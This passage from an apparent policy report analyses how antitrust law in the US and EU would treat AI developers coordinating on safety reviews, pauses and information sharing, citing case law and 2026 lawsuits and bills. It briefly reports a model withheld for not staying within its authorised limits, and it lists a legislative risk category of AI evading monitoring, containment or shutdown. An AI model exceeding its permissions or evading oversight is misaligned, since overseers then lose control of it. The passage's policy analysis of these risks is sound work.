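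### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once there is an agreement, a court chooses between two tests. Under the per se rule, it condemns some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without weighing their benefits. Under the rule of reason, it weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), which has three steps:

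1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The companies show that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefits.

The law firm Holland & Knight argues that a court's choice of legal test would decide whether an agreement to slow AI development is lawful. Such an agreement could count as a limit on output, which courts usually treat like price fixing. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes. A developer's lawyers would therefore be cautious even if they thought the company would probably win.

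Courts don't apply the per se rule to every limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges had agreed to limit how many of their football games appeared on television. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason because teams must agree on some rules to have a sport, but it still struck down the limit. AI developers would find it harder to argue that their product requires cooperation, since they already build and sell models separately. They could argue more narrowly that a trusted safety rating can't exist unless several of them accept the same test.

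### Is safety a defence?

The most important case for a safety body is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from quoting a price before a customer had chosen them, so customers could not compare bids. The society said that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, leading to unsafe buildings and bridges.

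The Supreme Court held that companies can't defend an agreement under the rule of reason by arguing that competition itself is harmful, so it did not consider whether the claim was true. Badly made cars, drugs, food and many other products can hurt people, and the Court thought an exception for every dangerous product would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believes competition is too dangerous has to persuade Congress to change the law.

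AI developers who want to slow down together make a very similar argument, that competition pushes each of them to skip safety work. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The argument may be economically correct and still fail in court, because it treats competition as the problem.

A good cause does not make an agreement legal either. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people in criminal cases refused new work until the city raised their very low fees. Better pay might well have improved their clients' defence. The Supreme Court still applied the per se rule and found the boycott illegal in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Holland & Knight doubts that even a compelling safety justification would protect an agreement that a court saw as purely a limit on output.

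The engineers' case leaves one possible defence, which is that joint review improves competition. The Court accepted that some professional rules can do this, and said that deception was a proper subject for a code of ethics. Buyers of AI models can't easily tell which model is safer, so a common test could help them choose and give developers a reason to compete on safety. This argument works best for harms to customers. Preventing a catastrophe is the strongest public reason for joint review but one of the weakest legal defences, because most victims would be people who never bought the model, and US courts have no settled way to count their safety as a benefit to competition.

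### The carmakers and pollution controls

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution-control equipment. The companies had described their work as a joint effort to solve the smog problem. They had agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free, which meant that no company could gain much by inventing a better device first.

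The government also alleged that the companies agreed on when to install the equipment. According to the complaint, the carmakers could have fitted 1962 models nationwide with a device that reduced fumes from the engine's crankcase, but they agreed to wait until 1963, although some had been willing to go ahead. They also allegedly agreed to tell California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers in 1964, the carmakers found that they could control them on the 1966 models.

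The case ended that October with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The carmakers admitted nothing, and no court ruled on the allegations. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted both their exchange of confidential technical information and their joint statements to regulators about pollution standards.

The case illustrates a risk of joint safety work. An organisation set up to solve a public problem can also assure each member that no rival will embarrass it by solving the problem first. AI developers could do the same if they agreed not to release a safety feature until everyone had it. A board's decision to hold back a dangerous model is different because it delays a hazard, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed a safeguard. That difference matters morally and might influence a prosecutor, but *Professional Engineers* makes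 it an uncertain defence in court.

### Who controls the standard?

Two later cases show what can happen when competitors write or interpret safety standards. The first involved the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose boiler code had been adopted by 46 states. A company called Hydrolevel had begun selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Unlike the market leader's product, it had a short time delay.

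An executive of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on that part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking the society about time delays. The society passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted a reply implying that devices with time delays were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

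In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though its leaders had not approved the scheme and the society had gained nothing from it. The volunteers had appeared to speak for the society, and the society was in the best position to stop them from abusing its reputation. An AI review body would face the same risk if an engineer on loan from one developer wrote a misleading report about another's model.

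The second case, *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), concerned the National Electrical Code, a set of safety rules written by the National Fire Protection Association. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law. A manufacturer proposed that the code permit plastic tubing for electrical wires in more buildings, and a committee of experts agreed. Steel tubing companies then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. It lost by 394 votes to 390.

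The largest steel tubing company, Allied Tube, argued that its campaign was a kind of lobbying, which antitrust law generally exempts. The Supreme Court rejected this because the association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake. The Court said private safety standards can benefit competition if experts set them on the merits, through procedures that keep interested companies from biasing the result. Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, so a body can follow its procedures exactly and still produce an illegal result. The case supports the design in which public members vote and company members only advise.

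### When can a joint body exclude a company?

A review body might expel a member that ignored its verdicts or refuse to admit a developer. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a cooperative of about 100 office supply shops that bought goods together had expelled one shop without a hearing or an explanation. The shop argued that this was an illegal boycott, and the lower court had agreed, partly because the cooperative had not given it a fair procedure.

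The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the per se rule does not apply to an expulsion unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that companies need in order to compete. Otherwise, the expelled shop must prove harm under the rule of reason. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

A small AI safety club could expel a member with little legal risk, but a body that included all the leading developers would have to be much more careful, especially if customers or cloud providers refused to deal with anyone who lacked its approval. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke* (1961), a manufacturer said that a gas industry association had twice refused to approve its heater after tests that competitors had influenced. Gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for the heater, which left customers with no reason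 to buy it even if they didn't care about the seal of approval. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead.

### How would the law treat the five functions?

No court has ruled on a shared review body for AI, so the table is an estimate based on these older cases.

| Function | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Warning other developers about a jailbreak | Exchanging release dates or plans for training runs |
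| Setting common standards | A minimum safety standard that any company may exceed | A rule that no company may offer more protection than the others |
| Joint testing | Independent testers using published criteria | A rival that can fail a product for reasons it need not explain |
| Advisory review | A public opinion that each company is free to ignore | A private understanding that everyone will obey |
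| Binding review | A decision on one model's evidence, with an appeal to independent experts | A verdict that makes every company delay its products |

**Sharing information** usually falls under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that even exchanging price information does not always harm competition. A jailbreak report can prevent attacks and does very little to help a rival predict prices or products. But ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, has warned that an alliance of large AI companies could violate Section 1 if its partners shared sensitive information. Sharing technical secrets can also cause trouble, as in the carmakers' case, because a company has less reason to invent a safeguard if every rival gets it immediately. A body could reduce that problem by sharing details of a danger while letting each developer keep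 its own solution.

**Common standards** are also likely to be judged under the rule of reason, and *Allied Tube* gives a fairly clear idea of how to write them. The body should explain the technical basis for each requirement, let outsiders comment, and prevent any group of competitors from controlling the vote. A standard could still favour the companies that wrote it, for example by requiring security equipment that only the largest companies can afford.

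**Joint testing** adds the danger seen in *Hydrolevel*, that someone will use the body's name against a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange of tests avoided most of this danger because it covered only already public models and neither company promised to withdraw a model that did badly. Testing before release would give a rival more influence, so independent testers would be legally safer as well as more credible.

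**Advisory review** has a favorable precedent in medicine. In 1980, the American Academy of Ophthalmology called a new eye operation "experimental" and urged caution until researchers knew more. Surgeons who performed the operation sued because they lost business. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), a federal appeals court ruled for the academy because it had stated an opinion and had not stopped anyone from performing, buying or paying for the operation. A board that says a model is unsafe would be in much the same position, as long as each developer really decides for itself what to do next.

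Binding review is the function most vulnerable to a competition law challenge. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers tried to stop manufacturers from copying its members' designs. It inspected shops, held hearings, fined its own members, and refused to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The guild said it was fighting a genuine wrong, but in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop these practices, partly because the guild had set itself up as a private government with its own courts. An AI body that investigated developers, punished them and organised a boycott would look uncomfortably similar to the guild.

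The developers could reply that a binding verdict on one model is part of a real safety programme, so a court should apply the rule of reason. This argument is strongest when only the developer whose model failed has to wait. In the invented case described earlier, Developer B also held back its model, which had never failed a test. In a competitive market, Developer A's customers could have gone to B while A fixed the problem. A coordinated pause takes away that choice, so it is the hardest form of review to defend, even though it may do the most to reduce the pressure to race.

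### Why a test is easier to defend than a date

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, finish training similar models on 1 March. They have agreed not to release a model until its safeguards stop 99.5% of misuse attempts. A needs four weeks to meet the standard, B needs nine and C needs 14. A therefore releases its model on 29 March, B on 3 May and C on 7 June. Customers get each model as soon as it passes, and A gains a five-week lead over B because it is better at safety.

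If they instead agreed that nobody would release a model before 7 June, A's customers would wait ten extra weeks for a model that was ready in March, and A would get no reward for its better safeguards. The date wouldn't guarantee safety either, because C could release its model on 7 June even if its safeguards had failed. At the third step of the rule of reason, a plaintiff could point out that the test was less restrictive and protected the public better. A court might not reach that step, because an agreed date looks like a plain limit on output.

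Limits on training have a similar weakness. If the three developers agreed to cap computing power, they would be limiting the quality of each other's products, however good their safeguards were. Holland & Knight identifies three things developers might agree to limit, each of which raises its own antitrust questions: computing power, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. The firm expects a court to see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

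The developers could reasonably answer that a test before release comes too late if the danger arises during training. But they could deal with that danger through a checkpoint during training. For example, a developer whose model could break into computer systems without help would have to show that its security was adequate before continuing. A company with good security could go on training at once.

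Requiring a test can also amount to agreeing on a delay. If the developers knew that nobody could reach 99.99% before the autumn, requiring that score would have the same effect as agreeing not to release until then. The body would need technical reasons for the number it chose, and preferably evidence from people with no product to sell. It should also let developers exceed the standard and advertise it, because a common maximum would remove the competition on safety that makes a common test defensible.

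### The 2026 class action

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the United States (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs live in Florida and California (Mathur-Ashton, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, 2026).

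The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. They say the companies reached this agreement mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's essay, but began coordinating months earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they cite the July statement in which senior employees described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

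The plaintiffs say their injury is a less valuable subscription. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes their argument that companies harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would require. The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Professional Engineers*.

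The plaintiffs have yet to prove any of these allegations, and they face two obvious difficulties. The first is to show that the companies made an agreement and did not simply share an opinion. In his reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but his only specific promise was the one about embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators don't limit output, and Holland & Knight notes that a company can invite them without coordinating with anyone. The plaintiffs could rely on *Interstate Circuit* to argue that Amodei proposed a joint plan and his rivals accepted it, but they would still need evidence that the rivals had committed to a slower pace.

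The second difficulty is proving that the agreement harmed subscribers, which they must do to recover damages. They would have to show that better models would have arrived sooner without it. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra only after finding that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, and Anthropic had its own safety reasons for its November delay, so each company had a reason to wait that did not depend on its rivals. The plaintiffs might answer that the companies found it easier to act on those reasons because they knew their rivals were slowing down too. Internal messages could help settle the question if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to see them.

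The four companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the lawsuit, and no detailed reply to the allegations had been reported by early December. Before the suit, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work on safety commitments, whereas Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver in his essay.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case from the others and move it to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. Koenig (2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. Arbitration can matter a lot in consumer cases because companies' terms often require each customer to bring a separate claim, and few people will do that over a monthly subscription.

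On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. The decision concerns how the case will proceed, not whether the companies broke the law. As of 4 December 2026, it was the latest reported ruling, and no court was reported to have decided whether an agreement existed, whether it harmed anyone, or whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

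A developer could be sued for failing to slow down enough, as well as for slowing down jointly with its rivals. On 12 November, four nonprofit organisations asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* says the case relies on California's unfair competition law and on alleged dangers to public health and property. Despite that law's name, this is not an antitrust case.

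### Article 101 and the EU's exemption test

A body that reviewed models for sale in Europe would also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between EU countries. The article lists agreements to limit or control "technical development" as an example, and an agreement to slow AI research would closely resemble that.

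Article 101 also covers decisions by industry associations and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, one company's genuinely public announcement is not usually a concerted practice, but it could become part of one if rivals respond with their own announcements. A European lawyer would therefore look carefully at an exchange like the one on 12 September, even though it was public.

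Some agreements are so likely to do harm that the Commission need not prove their effects. This resembles the US per se rule, with the difference that companies can still defend even these agreements under Article 101(3). They must prove four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
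3. Every restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
4. The companies still compete over a substantial part of the products concerned.

A common safety test could plausibly meet all four conditions. It would give customers better information, and developers would still compete on price, quality and speed. An agreed release date would probably fail the third condition, because a test could provide the same protection while restricting competition less. An industry-wide pause would be hard to justify under the fourth condition as well, at least if it covered most frontier models and lasted a long time.

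The most encouraging example is an agreement among washing machine manufacturers. In the late 1990s, manufacturers with more than 90% of European sales agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient machines. The Commission accepted that this restricted competition, since some cheap models would disappear and prices might rise. It still exempted the agreement in January 2000, because buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and it estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs.

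In its decision, the Commission counted benefits to people who had not bought a machine, which US courts are reluctant to do. That approach would help an AI review body, since most of the people it protects would not be its members' customers. But the manufacturers could measure electricity use, and their customers also saved money. AI developers would have to estimate how much a rule reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. They would also have to convince the Commission that the users who waited for a model got a fair share of the benefit.

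By contrast, on 8 July 2021 the Commission punished a joint technical project by BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche. The carmakers had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust by spraying a liquid called AdBlue into it to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger AdBlue tank could use more of the liquid and clean its exhaust more thoroughly, or go further between refills.

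From 2009 to 2014, the carmakers coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel on one tank. They also exchanged sensitive information and reached an understanding about how much AdBlue their cars would use on average. Each company then knew that its rivals were unlikely to clean their exhaust much better than the law required. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, without also accusing it of fixing prices or dividing up customers.

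The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, for a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part and settled. The Commission reduced the fines because the case was the first of its kind, so a later group of companies could not expect the same discount.

The Commission also told the carmakers that it had no concerns about them standardising the tank's filler opening, discussing the quality of AdBlue, or jointly developing dosing software. For AI developers, the nearest equivalents would be a shared format for reporting incidents or a jointly built test. An understanding that no developer would make a model safer than the law required would be much closer to the carmakers' agreement on tank sizes.

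## Do developers need an antitrust exemption?

The debate over exempting developers from US antitrust law is mainly about agreements to slow down together. Such agreements are much harder to defend than shared warnings, common standards or joint tests, but both sides often treat "safety cooperation" as a single activity.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most joint safety work would probably be lawful under the rule of reason, but argues that the fear of an investigation or lawsuit still deters developers. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. The next year, without an exemption, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information. So the fear has not stopped the easier kinds of cooperation. Whether it has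 stopped the more demanding kinds is harder to tell, because developers also have commercial reasons to avoid those.

### Who could sue?

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and private plaintiffs, such as customers and competitors, bring most US antitrust cases. One agency's promise not to sue doesn't prevent anyone else from suing, so developers need to know which plaintiffs each kind of protection would stop.

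### What do the existing routes protect?

A company can ask the Justice Department for a **business review letter** by describing something it plans to do. The department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Even a favourable reply states only the department's present intention. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so developers would have to ask before they began. Felstead sees no legal barrier to a request from AI developers, and suggests they may not have asked because a refusal to answer would add to the uncertainty. A review body with written rules would be a good candidate for a letter, since the department could examine who votes and what information rivals can see.

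In a 2014 policy statement on cyber threats, both federal antitrust agencies said that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it. Warnings about jailbreaks are similar to this kind of information, unlike release dates. The statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs, but Mondaq, a publisher of law firm commentary, notes that courts may still find such guidance persuasive.

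**The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015** offers stronger protection because it creates an actual antitrust exemption, which also applies in private suits. Companies may share information about a cybersecurity threat, or help each other deal with one, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption would probably cover a report that hackers were trying to steal model weights, but probably not a report that a model could help someone design a biological virus, because that threat isn't to a computer system. The law lapsed in autumn 2025 and Congress then revived it temporarily, so developers would need to check that it was still in force.

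**The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** protects joint research ventures. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and if the ventures notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would cover developers that jointly designed safety tests or exchanged technical benchmarks. But the guarantee of the rule of reason applies only to companies making or carrying out a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify. The Act also excludes most agreements that restrict how members sell their products or what other research they do. A joint pause would probably fall under one of these exclusions. Exclusion wouldn't make the pause illegal, but a court would be free to apply the per se rule.

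**The 2004 law on standards bodies** extended the same protections to organisations that write voluntary standards. This could help the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), but only if it used open and balanced procedures and allowed appeals. A body controlled by its three founders might not qualify. The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages over a standard they helped write.

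**The Defense Production Act** lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. In 2020, the government used the Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The Act offers the only existing antitrust protection that could plausibly cover an agreement on the pace of AI development. But the government would have to conclude that slower development helped national defence. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

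| Route | Government suits | Private suits | Agreements on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | States the Justice Department's present intention; the FTC and states can still sue | No protection | Developers could ask, but even a favourable reply would not be binding |
| 2014 policy statement | Reassurance from the two federal agencies about technical cyber information | No protection, though courts may find it persuasive | Not covered |
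| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Exemption for sharing about cyber threats | The same exemption | Not covered |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research | Rule of reason, and no triple damages if the venture notifies the government | Probably excluded |
| 2004 standards law | Rule of reason for the standards body | The same, with no triple damages for the body after notification; members stay exposed | Not covered |
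| Defense Production Act | A defence for approved agreements | The same defence | Possible, with the president's approval |

### What did the withdrawn guidelines do?

Until December 2024, developers could also consult guidelines that the two federal agencies had published in 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In the guidelines, the agencies said they would apply the rule of reason to a restriction if it was reasonably necessary to a joint project that made the companies more efficient, even if the restriction might otherwise fall under the per se rule.

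The guidelines also described "safety zones", in which the agencies would presume a collaboration was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered research projects with at least three independent rivals capable of doing similar work.

The agencies then withdrew the guidelines. The withdrawal did not change the Sherman Act or any court decision, and the guidelines had never prevented private lawsuits. Losing the safety zones mattered little to leading AI developers, because a body that included most of them would have been too large to qualify. The explanation of necessary restrictions was more useful, because a review body's lawyers could have cited it to argue that joint testing works only if members must obey the verdict, though the agencies might not have agreed.

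The agencies held a public inquiry in 2026 into new guidance on collaboration. In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance specific to AI safety, but no finished replacement for the 2000 guidelines had been reported by early December. Felstead wants the agencies to issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research, or at least a promise to judge such research under the rule of reason.

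### Who wants a waiver?

Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver follows from the second step of his plan, in which companies would coordinate on the pace of progress. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need a waiver. Asianet Newsable, summarising a Bloomberg report, said the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow development. Both companies could therefore be right about the law, because OpenAI could hold its talks without a waiver, while Anthropic would need one to carry out the rest of Amodei's plan without legal risk.

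Current and former antitrust officials mostly doubted that an exemption was necessary. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He worries that large developers would use the combination to keep out competitors. For example, they could support safety rules that small companies can't afford to follow, then cooperate with each other without facing antitrust suits.

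Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate safety collaboration.

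These statements should reassure a developer that wants to report a jailbreak to its rivals, but they are much less helpful to one that wants to join a pause. Neither Woodward nor Kanter said that a coordinated slowdown would be legal, and a meeting with Woodward wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' class action that began in September. Kanter's point that each company can make its own products safe doesn't address the argument about racing. If officials want joint slowdowns to stay illegal, their real objection is that an exemption would be harmful, not that it would be unnecessary.

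Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an antitrust exemption, calling it "a ruse" by the big AI companies. They want to structure safety talks without it until Washington has better leadership. Senator Josh Hawley said on 30 September that companies should get no exemption and should not collude "any further". He proposed making them liable for harm caused by AI agents they design recklessly.

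Liability could reduce the need for coordination by making each company pay for more of the damage it causes. But because bankruptcy limits what a company can pay, liability works less well for the largest disasters, which are the main reason for wanting a shared body.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, takes a position closer to Woodward's. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. This is a good reason to try the existing routes first, at least for testing and information sharing.

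### Could Congress exempt only safety pauses?

Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing would carry very different legal risks. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing, because the developers make no agreement, and none in a pause that the law requires. A pausing agreement carries a considerable risk of being condemned as per se illegal. A mutual auditor would give developers a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason, especially if the auditor were independent and used objective tests. But one company's failed test would still limit what its rivals could sell.

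He also raises a problem with the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing. But the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and a court might see the arrangement as an agreement between two competitors to limit output.

For pauses, Felstead mainly suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress could protect pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if the companies agree on them through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. For information sharing, he supports an exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law, and cites a draft that the Law Reform Institute was preparing in May 2025. The draft covered companies exchanging information or assistance to address risks from frontier models.

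These changes would need an act of Congress. An agency can explain how it reads an existing exemption, as the FTC did for workers' organisations in January 2025, but it cannot create a new one, as Mondaq points out.

### What would the Banks–Schiff bill allow?

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed such an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). They introduced it on 23 July, according to AIP's bill tracker (2026). It covers six kinds of risk:

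- China or another hostile country steals, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI gives substantial help to someone making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes its operators to lose control of it.
- AI makes it much harder for people to monitor it, contain it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
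- Poor security lets outsiders copy or tamper with AI, either for a hostile country or in a way that creates a substantial risk of the other harms.

Companies could exchange information about these risks and lend each other staff, software or equipment to deal with them. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, although news reports described the bill mainly as a measure on information sharing. The bill would therefore protect some decisions by a binding review board and some coordinated pauses.

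Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. Felstead wanted pauses to be transparent and temporary, but the notice would stay secret and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

The companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", though the bill allows an insubstantial part of their conduct, and only that, to have another purpose. In the earlier hypothetical, Developer A's model can break into a well-defended network and Developer B holds back a similar one. Both could argue they were reducing the risk of cyberattacks. But if B's emails showed that it had supported a longer pause to catch up with A, B might lose its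 protection.

Customers could still sue, and the developers would have to raise the exemption as a defence. A court might not rule on that defence until it had examined the developers' internal messages, so even a successful defence could be slow and expensive. The exemption also wouldn't protect developers from Article 101 in the European Union.

A review board would need to know whether one notice could cover all its future verdicts. The bill requires a notice to include details of the specific risk and restriction, so it would be safest to send one before each verdict that delayed a rival's model. That would be manageable for a few major decisions a year but awkward in an emergency, although the lack of a waiting period would help.

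Morgan Reed, who runs the trade group ACT and backs the bill, says the bill's safeguards limit the protection to good-faith security work and do not excuse anticompetitive conduct (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Some of the safeguards are substantial. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example because a pause would let a careless competitor take the lead.

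But the bill's explicit statement that it does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts applies only to information sharing. For joint delays, courts would have to rely on the rule about exclusive purpose. It is unclear whether members could jointly refuse to deal with a developer that wouldn't pause, if they claimed to do so only for safety.

A similar proposal in the House would have given the government more control. Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, would have required notice to the FTC as well as the attorney general. Companies would have lost the exemption if either decided that they were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. The amendment also protected only the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, whereas the Senate bill explicitly protects the agreement itself. Developers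 would probably prefer the Senate bill, but Ferguson's "moat-digging" objection would also be stronger against that version.

### Did the exemption survive in the defence bill?

The senators' best chance of passing the exemption in 2026 was to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that Schiff and Banks filed an amendment to the defence bill on 13 July, ten days before they introduced their own bill. The amendment was probably the same proposal or an earlier version of it.

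By mid-September, Bloomberg had reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the proposal was part of the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year. Her headline says only that they "sought" to add it, which leaves some doubt about whether it was still in the bill. Hawley's opposition later that month showed that not every Republican supported it.

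*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the final defence bill at the end of November. Much of the argument by then was about limits on chip exports to China. As of 4 December, no one had publicly confirmed that the exemption was in the final text. If Congress leaves it out and doesn't pass the separate bill before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

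## What would make a developer obey a verdict?

An antitrust exemption would let developers promise each other to obey a review board, but a developer might still break that promise when a rejection would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. It would consider how likely the others were to notice a breach and what they could do about it.

### What could a body detect?

A forbidden release is the easiest breach to notice, because a developer can't sell a model without telling customers it exists. It is harder to tell whether the model on sale is the one the board approved. Reviewers could record a fingerprint of the approved weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. They could also buy access like any other customer and repeat some of their tests.

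A developer might try to avoid these checks by secretly supplying a model to a few customers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would let developers keep some releases confidential for security reasons, but they would have to send the Commerce Department a report on the model by the time of release. A shared body could demand similar notice from its members.

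Internal use of a model leaves fewer traces outside the company than a release does. A review body could interview staff and read the logs of who used the model and for what. But a verdict against internal use would have to allow further testing so the developer could find out what went wrong, and the developer could describe ordinary work as testing. If hundreds of employees used a forbidden model every day, one of them would probably object, but a small team could keep the secret for longer. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, which is a long gap if the model is speeding up research.

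A large training run is hard to hide physically. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach that figure and would draw more than 100 megawatts. The data centre's owner and the power company would notice, but they wouldn't know whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find out, a review body would need the tamper-evident computing records described earlier.

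Shorter runs are much easier to hide. A round of reinforcement learning using 1% as much computing power would occupy the same chips for about seven hours. It might still make an existing model considerably more capable, so a coordinated pause that covered such work would be very difficult to police. The bill counts the original training and all later rounds together, so a developer cannot escape the rules by dividing a run into pieces, but enforcing this still requires someone to find the pieces.

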